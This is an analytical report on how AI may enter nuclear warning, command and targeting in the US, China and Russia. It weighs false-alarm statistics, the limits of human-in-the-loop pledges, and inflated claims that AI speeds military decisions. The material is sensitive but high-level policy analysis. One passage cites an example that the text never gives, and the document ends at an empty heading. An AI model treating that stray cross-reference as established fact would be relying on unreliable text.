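| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missile's engines | Telling a missile from sunlight, a fire or a space launch |
| 1–4 | Warning crews check the sensors and report how confident they are | Combining sensor data and spotting faulty equipment |
| 4–10 | Officers hold a conference call, reach the president and brief him | Summarising the attack and predicting where it will land |
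| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the warheads as they come over the horizon | Counting warheads and separating them from decoys |
| 15–25 | The president decides | Updating and ranking strike options |
| 25–30 | Crews receive the order, check that it is genuine and carry it out | Finding working links for the message |

American warning crews look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, so they check infrared satellite warnings against radar. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm from a satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo. On this timeline, a president who waits for the radars has about ten minutes left to decide.

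A missile launched from a submarine leaves much less time. Detection and the first assessment take about 4 minutes, and crews need about 5 to receive, check and carry out an order. If the flight lasts 12 minutes, that leaves about 3 to find the president, brief him and get a decision. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

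These deadlines apply only if the president wants to launch the land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. American submarines at sea would probably survive the attack, so he could retaliate later instead.

### Where AI could enter

The American nuclear command system has more than 200 parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). They expect the military to use AI mainly for warning and decision support, and secondarily for targeting.

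Warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track possible launches, so sensor analysis is the most natural place to start adding AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or flag readings that suggest a sensor is malfunctioning. Developers could train such software on many recordings of missile tests, space launches and conventional missile attacks, but they have no recordings of a large nuclear attack because there has never been one.

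Once several sensors have detected missiles in the air, software can estimate where most of them will land. Judging the intent behind a launch is harder. Three missiles heading for Alaska might be the start of a war, a test that went wrong or the act of a rogue commander. Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context to tell whether a threat is genuine.

AI could also help messages get through when jamming or an explosion cuts some communication links, because software could find a working route faster than a person. The software would not need to read or change the messages, so it seems less dangerous than software that interprets an attack. A routing error could still delay an order to launch or an order to stop.

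Maintenance is one of the safer uses of AI because decisions don't have to be made within minutes. A program might predict that a radio's power supply will fail next month, and a technician could inspect the part before anyone relied on the prediction.

Using AI to plan strike options is riskier. Staffs prepare these options in advance, but Saltini and colleagues describe "adaptive targeting", in which AI would update and reorder the targets as new intelligence arrived. A president with a few minutes to decide may look closely at only the first two or three options, so the software's ranking would strongly influence the choice.

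### What the United States has documented

General Anthony Cotton made some of the clearest public statements about AI in nuclear command. Until December 2025 he led US Strategic Command, which plans and conducts American nuclear operations. In October 2024 he claimed that AI and data analytics provide "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). The command's 2025 statement to Congress was the first to include a section on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In it, Cotton described AI as central to modernising NC3.

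The same testimony suggests that much of this work had yet to be done. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) quotes Cotton as saying there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture. Cotton also asked for data scientists and for computing platforms that could work at several levels of classification.

Much of the American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system dates from the Cold War, and modernising it gives engineers a chance to add AI. They can install new software when they replace a radar's old computers, for example, but they have to keep the old system working throughout, which is a good reason to be slow to add untested programs.

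Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. He listed these separately, alongside new conventional weapons, so his remark does not show how much of the AI is going into NC3. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that the command is setting up an "NC3 Innovation Alliance" with companies and universities. The alliance is a way to find technology, so its creation does not show that the command has installed any.

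#### Projects for missile warning

By early 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi mentions no evidence that warning crews now rely on it, so this report can safely grade it no higher than "prototyped".

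In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit requested a more ambitious tool, the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, which is still only at the request stage. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that it would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports, then produce alerts with confidence scores. The unit wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Bidders have to show that their software detects and identifies events faster and more accurately than existing systems.

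The request covers space and missile threats in general and does not describe the software as part of NC3. That distinction may not last, because most American NC3 systems also support conventional missions. An alert from a tool bought for missile defence could reach the officers who assess a nuclear attack. The unit also wants the alerts to work with an analyst involved, with a person supervising, or in "automated workflows".

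#### What outsiders infer

Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that advanced AI is already being integrated into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Among other evidence, they cite OpenAI's agreement to let researchers with security clearances test its models at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Anthropic has a classified project with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, to assess its model's nuclear-related abilities and risks.

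This is weak evidence about command systems. The laboratories design and maintain weapons but do not run the warning network, and testing whether a model is dangerous does not mean deciding to use it. The warhead agency's AI strategy, which Saalman summarises, covers parts design, computer simulation, manufacturing and stockpile maintenance.

In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They add that some progress continues, for instance in protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyber attacks. Even *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a more alarming article in The New Republic, describes a future that "we're hurtling toward", which implies that it has not yet arrived.

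The public evidence for current AI use in American nuclear command is therefore strongest for cybersecurity. Software that looks for network intruders doesn't detect missiles, but it could still affect a decision if it wrongly shut down a link in a crisis.

### What China has disclosed

China's government has described its aims in much more detail than its equipment. In a November 2025 white paper, it listed early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities it is building for its nuclear forces, but it did not describe the software. Saalman finds that most information about Chinese nuclear command, control and communications comes from secondary sources inside and outside the country.

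A 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, assesses that China is developing warning satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and radars for detecting stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. Staff at theatre command posts would analyse the data. In a nuclear campaign, orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional operations. This would save time but also remove several people who might question an order.

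The Pentagon's 2025 report on China estimates that Chinese satellites can detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds, and that a warning can reach a command centre in about three to four minutes. These times are close to the American ones. The Pentagon also believes that China wants to be able to launch a counterstrike on warning, before the first enemy warhead lands.

China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Without a warning system, a Chinese leader has no reason to decide within minutes. Better warning would give him the option of launching before the incoming missiles land, but he would have only minutes to decide whether to use it.

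More sensors produce more data, which makes AI more useful for sorting it. Saltini and colleagues note that China also has a simpler NC3 system, with less old equipment to refit, so it can add new technology quickly. These are reasons to expect AI in Chinese nuclear command, but not evidence that it is there. Saalman writes only that AI would "ostensibly" help the PLA's missile force sift data and pass on its analysis.

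Chinese scholars disagree about whether using AI in nuclear warning and command systems would be wise. In 2018 researchers at Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when nuclear powers distrust one another, but they also feared that it would help the United States find China's mobile missiles. Lu Chuanying, who once headed a research centre on cyberspace governance, has warned that leaders in an emergency may doubt the decisions of a system they cannot inspect. Nobody outside the government knows how much these academic arguments influence what the PLA installs.

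### Russia and Perimeter

Russia has replaced much of its Soviet warning equipment with new Voronezh radars and Tundra satellites. There is little public evidence about AI in either. Writers on AI and nuclear weapons tend instead to mention Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, cites it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as an early example of the issue.

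Soviet engineers built Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed the country's leaders. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Former Soviet officers have described roughly how it works, though their accounts differ in places.

In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. Sensors then look for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation, while the system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff. If it detects explosions and the General Staff does not answer, authority to launch passes to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. If they decide to launch, they fire rockets that fly across the country and transmit launch orders by radio to the missiles below.

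This procedure is a short list of conditions that engineers could write down in advance, so it does not require software that learns from examples. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. The military may have modernised it since, but we cannot infer from its age or reputation whether it now includes AI.

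Perimeter's designers argued that the system would give a Soviet leader more time to decide. If he received an unclear warning, he could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. The argument holds only if he trusts the system, and if the sensors and the officers in the bunker make no mistakes.

### What governments have promised

In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Correll supported this rule before his confirmation, in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. The US promise on AI covers more than the president's final decision, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits to keeping a person "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear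 use.

The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and assessment that come before the president's decision. But the Pentagon did not define which actions are critical or how much the human has to do, so an officer who takes two seconds to click "confirm" on a machine's assessment is arguably in the loop.

It is less clear how firmly the promise binds the present government. The Trump administration did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025, so the latest is still the Biden administration's from 2022. Cotton repeated the 2022 wording to Congress in March 2025, two months after the change of president, so it was still Strategic Command's position then.

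In 2023 members of both chambers of Congress introduced bills to ban federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control", but the bills did not pass. Congress instead declared it US policy, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The policy statement is not a ban, and it does not specifically mention the sensors and assessments that would lead a president to give the order.

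In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Joe Biden of the United States jointly "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This promise is narrower than the American posture review because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. It also includes no way to check whether either side complies. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step.

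A year later China used broader wording. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government wrote that people should "take the ultimate responsibility" for military AI and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control. The passage does not mention the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman sees this as a return to the language China had used at the United Nations in 2021. The broader wording could prove weaker, because the government did not define "relevant", and a warning satellite's software is not obviously a weapons system. Still, there is no sign that China has withdrawn the 2024 statement.

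Russia has made no comparable public promise on AI. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ordinary circumstances, that would rule out a computer making the decision, but the document was not written with AI in mind, and the public text does not explain how it applies to Perimeter. In talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have argued that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

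A government could keep all of these promises and still let software shape most of what its leader knows. Suppose one program labels a heat source as a missile with 98 percent confidence, a second predicts that the missile will hit Washington, and a third ranks three possible responses. An officer reads the results aloud, and the president picks the first response. A person has made the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, and the officer was in the loop. But if the officer sees only the programs' conclusions, he has little to check them against.

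The United States holds conventional weapons to a looser standard of human involvement than nuclear weapons, which leaves another gap. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its officials have resisted the stricter phrase "human control". A system that serves both kinds of forces could produce an alert under the looser standard that is then used in a nuclear briefing.

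### Would AI give leaders more time?

Supporters expect AI to process information faster and to remove false alarms before they reach a leader. Faster processing can save time only at the stages where people or computers are working on data. If software cut the warning crews' assessment from three minutes to one, the officers could call the president two minutes earlier.

But the radars would detect the warheads no sooner, because software cannot change when a warhead comes over the horizon. A president who waits for radar confirmation would have a longer briefing but the same 10 minutes to decide afterwards. The two minutes would matter more for a submarine-launched missile, where they would raise the time for briefing and decision from 3 minutes to 5.

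#### What caused past false alarms

The causes of past false alarms vary, and so does the help that AI might have given.

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar station in Greenland reported a large missile attack, reportedly with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day.

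On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack after data from a training scenario got into the live warning system. Crews checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. In June 1980, the screens showed changing numbers of missiles because a 46-cent computer chip had failed.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off high clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

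On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin before it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

Better sensor software might have prevented the alarms of 1960 and 1983 if its training data had included a moonrise as that radar detected it and sunlight at the angle that caused the second alarm. The original engineers had not anticipated either, and people choosing training data could also miss the next unusual case. As the Greenland example shows, a system can assign high confidence to a wrong result when it encounters something its designers never considered.

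AI might not have helped in 1979, because the training data on the screens was designed to look like a real attack, and a program that judged only the pattern would probably have classified it as one. In 1980, ordinary error checking in the messages between computers could have exposed the fault. The 1995 rocket was real, so an accurate detector would still have reported it. A language model that searched incoming messages for launch notices might have been more useful, if it had access to the mail of the office that received the notice.

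#### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Using AI to remove false alarms would be useful even if it gave leaders no extra time to decide. In 1980 senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that officers had had to evaluate about 150 false alarms from the American warning system in eighteen months. Four of these put bomber or missile crews on higher alert.

The value of a better filter depends on how rare real attacks are. In a simplified example, a warning system never misses an attack but produces one serious false alarm a year, and the yearly chance of a real attack is one in a thousand. Over a thousand years, we would expect 1,000 false alarms and one real alarm, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 1,001.

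Now suppose that AI cuts the number of false alarms tenfold. Over the same thousand years, there would be 100 false alarms instead of 1,000, and one real one. That is a large improvement, but the chance that an alarm is real would rise to only 1 in 101.

The software would have to reduce false alarms to one every thousand years for an alarm to be as likely to be true as false. Nobody could show by ordinary testing that it did. Even ten years without a false alarm would be statistically compatible with a rate of about one every three or four years. Engineers can test the software on simulated events, but only of kinds they have thought of.

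Fewer false alarms could also make each remaining one more dangerous. Crews who see one every year learn to be sceptical, but if false alarms come only every ten years, the crew on duty may never have dealt with one and may have heard many times that the new software is reliable.

Even with the improved software, a peacetime alarm would almost certainly be false, but an alarm in a crisis could be quite credible. Suppose the chance of attack during one very tense week is one in a hundred. With one false alarm a year, the chance of a false alarm that week is about one in 52, so an alarm would be real about a third of the time. With the improved software, it would be real about 84 percent of the time.

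That conclusion depends on the one-in-a-hundred estimate, which is a guess about what an enemy leader will do. The false-alarm rate might also rise in a crisis, since both sides would fly more aircraft, move more missiles and jam more radars. If a program gave the president a figure of 84 percent, the figure would not show either uncertainty.

A filter can also reject signs of a real attack. If developers set the software to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, it will produce fewer false alarms but be more likely to miss a small or unusual launch. Governments that fear a surprise attack may therefore accept more false alarms than the technology makes necessary.

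#### Keeping the sensors independent

Checking alarms against a second kind of sensor can help more than improving the filter on the first. Suppose that only one in a thousand false satellite alarms coincides with a false radar detection. In the example with one false alarm a year, both sensors would then report a false attack once in a thousand years. Real attacks are equally rare in that example, so a confirmed alarm would have an even chance of being real.

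The calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. A fusion program could make them dependent, as the shared map did in the Russian village example, if a satellite's report made the program more likely to classify a faint radar echo as a warhead. To avoid this, the system would have to keep an assessment of each sensor's data made without the other's, and let crews see the two separately. In 1979 the crews could dismiss the attack on their screens because they could ask the sensor stations directly.

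#### Gaining time without AI

A president could gain more time by deciding not to launch land-based missiles on warning than by changing the software. The 25-minute deadline would disappear, and he could wait to see whether any warheads landed. The United States might lose many of those missiles in a real attack, but it would still have its submarines at sea.

Another possibility is to lower the alert level of the land-based missiles so that nobody can launch them within minutes. Correll opposed this in his written answers to the Senate, arguing that the missiles' readiness complicates an enemy's plans and deters any attack on them short of a full-scale one. On this view, deterrence justifies the short deadline, and AI can at best help the president understand more before it expires.

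## Do the tools make decisions faster?

AI tools speed up several of the steps that lead to a military decision, in some cases probably by a large factor. There is much less evidence that commanders decide sooner. The best-known figures are about staff size, writing simulation scenarios or drafting options, not the time from the first sign of a target to the order to strike it.

| Claim | Origin | What it measures | Baseline |
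|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 | US Army exercises, 2023–2024 | Staff needed | A targeting cell in the Iraq war |
| Targeting became ten times faster, with a further fivefold gain | An anonymous US official | "Targeting speed", without a definition | Work without computer vision, then without LLMs |
| A command team acted 43 percent faster | Chinese military researchers | Speed in a simulated landing | Reports disagree |
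| Software produced 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds | A Chinese university | Writing scenarios for simulations | 48 hours of human work |
| Evaluation fell from hours to minutes | An article on US military wargaming | Evaluation in Air Force experiments | Earlier practice, not described |
| AI drafted options faster and with fewer errors | A US Air Force experiment | Drafting courses of action | Military professionals |

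### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, roughly 20 people in the corps' targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American-led war that began in 2003. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's effect on productivity. The Iraq cell dealt with time-critical targets, which may escape or attack if not struck soon, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history.

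This comparison measures labour and may have little to do with speed. If both cells handled the same number of targets in the same time, output per person rose about a hundredfold, but no individual decision came any sooner. A cell of twenty can also work from a few vehicles, which are harder to find than a large headquarters, and the army can give everyone else another job. The smaller cell may also decide faster because fewer people have to agree, but the comparison does not measure that. CSIS does not say whether "performance" meant the number of targets, the time per target or the accuracy of the strikes.

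The two cells also worked in very different conditions. The one in Iraq faced a real enemy and its mistakes could kill people, whereas the organisers of an exercise know where the targets are. Drones, data links and ordinary software improved in the two decades between the cells, so Maven cannot account for the whole difference. A better test would give some exercise teams Maven and others the software it replaced, and time both on the same targets. CSIS says Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since the assessment, but gives no newer figure of this kind.

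### Ten times faster, then five times faster again

Even less evidence supports the speed gains that American officials quote for targeting. An anonymous NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that LLMs increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures, but there is no public account of which steps were timed or how often.

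A tenfold speedup from computer vision and a fivefold speedup from an LLM would make targeting fifty times faster only if both tools sped up the same work. Suppose an analyst spends 60 minutes looking through video and 40 minutes reading reports. If computer vision cuts the video work to 6 minutes and an LLM cuts the reading to 8, the job takes 14 minutes instead of 100, which is about seven times faster.

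CSIS also uses "tenfold" to describe the number of targets the United States could hit on the first day of the war with Iran, but a daily total doesn't measure how quickly anyone decided.

A tenfold gain is believable for some steps. If a drone films a road for ten hours and software picks out the half-hour in which vehicles appear, the analyst has a twentieth of the footage to watch. The time saved depends on how much of the footage the analyst would have watched without the software. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, nobody watched some of the video. Software that searches such video gives commanders information they would otherwise not have had, which is valuable but doesn't save time.

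### A simulated landing in China

Chinese military researchers have come closer to measuring how long decisions take. Bo Huang and colleagues at the National University of Defence Technology developed an AI agent to advise battalion commanders and described it in *Command Control and Simulation* on 12 March 2026. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), the agent uses LLMs to combine incoming reports, put the most important first and flag what the commander still does not know. For example, if three companies have reported from a beach and the fourth has been silent for twenty minutes, such a tool might alert the commander to the silence.

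The researchers tested the agent in a simulated amphibious landing with five military experts, who had served for an average of 12 years and had researched amphibious warfare. The result reported around the world was a 43 percent gain in speed, but news reports disagree about the baseline. CW Pakistan's article says the agent let the command team act 43 percent faster "than before", while its headline compares the system with human commanders. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, which cites the South China Morning Post, also gives experienced commanders as the baseline. 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* has the boldest headline, but its opening describes an agent designed to sit beside the commander.

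An agent that helps a team work faster is a useful assistant, but one that beats a team on its own might be a candidate to replace part of the staff.

The 43 percent figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that the team worked at 1.43 times its earlier speed, which would shorten a 100-minute job to about 70 minutes, or that the agent cut the time by 43 percent, which would shorten it to 57.

Five experts are also a very small sample, and if they worked as one team, the researchers observed only one team. If they worked separately, one slow person could produce most of the gain. For example, if four of them took 10 minutes without the agent and the fifth took 30, but each took 8 with it, the average time would fall from 14 minutes to 8, or by 43 percent, although four of the five improved by only 20 percent. The order of the trials could matter too, because people are usually quicker the second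 time they play through a landing, with or without an agent.

In January 2024 the South China Morning Post used another paper from this journal for a story about a Chinese military laboratory and commercial chatbots, and shares in Baidu, which makes one of the chatbots, fell 11.5 percent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the story completely misrepresented the paper, which contained neither a military AI nor an experiment on Baidu's model. It also called the paper vague and confusing. The 2026 reports may still be right, but a specific number in a news story about this journal is weak evidence until someone checks it against the method in the paper.

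The agent also recalled vital data with over 90 percent accuracy when the simulation added electronic jamming, which CW Pakistan says the human commanders could not match. That is plausible for a computer, but jamming harms a commander mainly by stopping new reports. Perfect recall of where the enemy was half an hour ago may be of little use if the enemy has moved.

### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

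The most striking figure comes from Xi'an Technological University, where Professor Fu Yanfang's team used DeepSeek to produce 10,000 military scenarios in 48 seconds. People would supposedly need 48 hours, or 3,600 times as long.

Claims about what the university's system could do grew as more outlets reported on it. GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025) cites the university's website and describes the achievement as automatically generating scenarios for simulations. State media seem to have understood it the same way, judging by the title of Global Times' *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025). DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) also reports that the software "generated" the scenarios, but adds that DeepSeek could "simulate" them. Later that year Reuters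 reported that the system could "assess" them and that, according to the university, AI had shortened the time between finding a target and carrying out an operation. Reuters said it could not verify the researchers' claims.

Writing a scenario is much less work than assessing one. A scenario sets out the starting conditions of a simulated battle, such as each side's forces and positions, the terrain and the weather. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different Chinese team, describe a way to automate the writing. Their software stores information about scenarios as a network of linked facts, which it uses to match the data for a new scenario with templates for its parts. It then generates several parts in parallel, and an LLM joins them into a complete scenario. They tested the method's efficiency and the accuracy of the scenario's elements, but neither test involved a commander choosing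 a plan.

Once a program has one good scenario, it can also easily produce many more by varying the details. For example, a landing with ten possible start times, ten kinds of weather, ten sizes of defending force and ten landing sites gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations, which an ordinary computer can list in much less than a second. The Xi'an team may have done something more sophisticated, but the total alone does not show that.

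The human baseline looks doubtful too. To write 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours, people would have to finish one about every 17 seconds. Even ten planners working in parallel would have less than three minutes for each. More likely, a staff needs 48 hours to prepare one scenario or a handful of them. GMT8 Press' wording allows this reading, since it gives 48 hours as the time a traditional commander takes "to arrange" and only then mentions the 10,000 possibilities. If so, the two times are for different jobs, and their ratio is a poor measure of the speedup.

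After the 48 seconds, someone still has to run the simulations. At one minute each on a single computer, 10,000 runs would take almost a week. A thousand computers would finish in ten minutes, but the staff would then have to work out which results deserved attention. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) points out that Chinese simulations lack the unpredictability and chaos of real combat. Running more simulations does not fix this, because all 10,000 share the same assumptions.

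### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested software against people more directly. In 2025 it ran the Decision Advantage Sprints (DASH), a series of experiments on planning by people and machines together. According to a January 2026 article on wargaming at the Army's staff college, quoted in Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, the sprints cut evaluation time from several hours to a few minutes. The quoted passage gives no method, and "evaluation" might mean anything from scoring a wargame to comparing complete plans. Defense.info considers the speed less important than the ability AI gives planners in wargames to explore many more options and their consequences.

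Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the best of several AI tools generated tactical courses of action faster than military professionals did, and with fewer errors. Battle management means deciding during a fight which aircraft, ship or battery does what. If a fighter has to turn back with engine trouble, for example, a battle manager has to find another aircraft with the right weapons and enough fuel. The experiment used a complex scenario involving several services.

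This is better evidence than the Xi'an figure because the experiment compared software with trained people and counted mistakes as well as time. It also suggests that decisions can be faster without being less accurate, at least when drafting options within known rules. A program can check the fuel and range of every aircraft each time, while a tired officer may forget one.

The result may overstate the software's advantage. It describes the best of several tools, and if six equally good tools are tested once, the luckiest will look better than it is. The Air Force could check this by testing the winning tool on a new scenario. Air Force training also does not usually cover the kind of scenario used, so the professionals were working outside their normal practice. Commanders may need help most in unfamiliar situations, but the gap could be much smaller in missions that crews rehearse every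 month.

A test of this kind also stops timing when the options appear, before a commander has read them. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a staff takes 20 minutes to draft three options and software drafts twelve in 10 seconds. If the commander spends two minutes on each option, he decides after 26 minutes with the staff's list and after about 24 with the software's. Although the software drafts 120 times faster, he decides only about two minutes earlier. He could save more time by reading only the top three, but he would be relying on the software to rank them correctly.

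### How much a faster step is worth

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole job speeds up when one step gets faster. If the step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. As that step speeds up, the other steps soon take up most of the time.

Cukor's estimate that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data makes a very favourable case for tools that speed up collection. If collection became ten times faster and analysis took as long as before, the whole job would take 0.03 + 0.097 = 0.127 of the original time, making it about 7.9 times faster. Work that used to fill an eight-hour shift would take about an hour. Analysis would then account for almost a quarter of the time, up from 3 percent, so speeding up collection further would bring a smaller benefit.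 Even if collection took no time at all, the job would be only about 33 times faster.

The Russian case is much less favourable. When Russian commanders plan and carry out a mission, they spend more than 55 percent of their time drafting, presenting and approving documents, according to an analysis reported by CSIS. They spend the rest deciding and coordinating communications, command and support. If software made everything except the paperwork ten times faster, the whole job would be only about 1.7 times faster, and ten hours of work would still take just under six.

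| What the software speeds up | Gain if that part is 10 times faster | Gain if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection, 97 percent of an analyst's time | 7.9 times | 33 times |
| Everything but paperwork, 45 percent of a Russian commander's time | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Paperwork, 55 percent of a Russian commander's time | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |

A Russian headquarters would therefore gain slightly more from making its paperwork ten times faster than from making everything else ten times faster. This makes the defence ministry's language tools more interesting than they first appear. However, an LLM can draft a document in seconds, but a general still has to read and sign it. If drafting accounts for half of the paperwork and only that half becomes ten times faster, the headquarters as a whole becomes only about 1.3 times as fast. An army could save more time, without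 AI, by abolishing some of the documents.

These calculations do not show that AI helps the United States more than Russia. Cukor was describing analysts, while the Russian study looked at commanders, and he gave his 97 percent figure in an interview, not from a time study. Glaz/Groza reportedly cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes, which shows that Russian units can gain a lot when a tool covers most of the steps in a job.

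### Lawyers, missiles and radio links

The launcher example better shows what happens in a strike, because several people and machines work in sequence. The figures below are invented, except that the artillery again needs 4 minutes to hit the target.

| Step | Minutes without the software | Minutes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Look through the imagery | 20 | 2 |
| Match it with other reports | 15 | 2 |
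| Compare weapons | 5 | 1 |
| Legal review | 10 | 10 |
| Commander's approval | 5 | 5 |
| Artillery strike | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 59 | 24 |

The software makes the three steps it handles eight times faster, and the whole process about two and a half times faster. The crew plans to leave within 30 minutes, and the headquarters can strike the shed before then only with the software. Officials who care about mobile targets therefore have good reason to want the tools, even if a claim of "ten times faster" is wrong for the process as a whole.

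But further improvements to the software can save at most 5 more minutes, and other problems can easily add more than that. If the artillery has run out of suitable rockets and the commander has to send an aircraft, which takes 12 minutes, the total rises to 32 minutes and the launcher escapes. Faster targeting makes such shortages more likely. A stock of missiles that would last ten days at the old rate lasts one day at ten times that rate, and after that, listing targets faster helps little until new missiles arrive.

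Jamming can have the same effect. The headquarters has 6 minutes to spare, so if the link to the artillery fails for 7 minutes, the order arrives too late. Bad links can also affect the earlier steps, because fusion software has to wait for the radar report or work without it. A time recorded in an exercise with working radios may therefore be a poor guide to the same headquarters' speed under electronic attack.

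Software can slow individual decisions if it produces work faster than people can check it. Suppose a military lawyer needs 10 minutes to review each target, so he can review six an hour. Before the software arrives, analysts send him five an hour and he keeps up. With the software, they send him 40. After the first hour, 34 targets are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait 5 hours and 40 minutes for its review unless someone moves it up the queue.

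The headquarters could bring in more lawyers, but that would reduce the saving in staff that made Scarlet Dragon so impressive. It could put fleeting targets first, so that only the fixed ones wait. Or the lawyer could spend 90 seconds on each target instead of 10 minutes, which would clear forty an hour. Decisions would then be faster because the lawyer checked less, but a chart of decision times would not show whether the gain came from that or from better software.

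### Using the saved time to think

Defenders of these tools can reply that commanders don't have to use all the saved time to strike sooner. If the software assembles a picture of the situation in 5 minutes instead of 40, people have more time for the difficult judgements. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the Pentagon's National Defense University, makes a similar argument, in which speed is not the only aim. It proposes giving AI the functions that are limited by speed, under human direction, while people remain responsible for interpretation and judgement.

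The *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, describes much the same division of work. According to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), the newspaper regularly assures readers that machines may sort sensor data, draft options and shorten the time between observation and action, while the commander keeps final authority and responsibility. Lim suspects that this promise may no longer hold.

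The reply is good when the deadline is fixed. In the launcher example, the commander has 6 spare minutes and could use them to send the drone over the farmhouse next door to look for people, but then the strike comes after 30 minutes instead of 24. He cannot use the same 6 minutes both to decide faster and to think longer, so an official who promises both should explain how a headquarters will divide the time.

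How officers divide the saved time between checking evidence and starting new targets will depend partly on what the headquarters rewards. If its superiors count strikes per day, a targeting officer with 6 free minutes has a strong incentive to start on the next target. A commander who wants officers to use the time for deliberation would probably have to set it aside in advance, for instance by requiring a second analyst to look at every target that is not about to move. The commander could also have the software record how long each reviewer looked at the evidence, to see whether they were using the saved minutes to check it.

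## Do the tools make decisions better?

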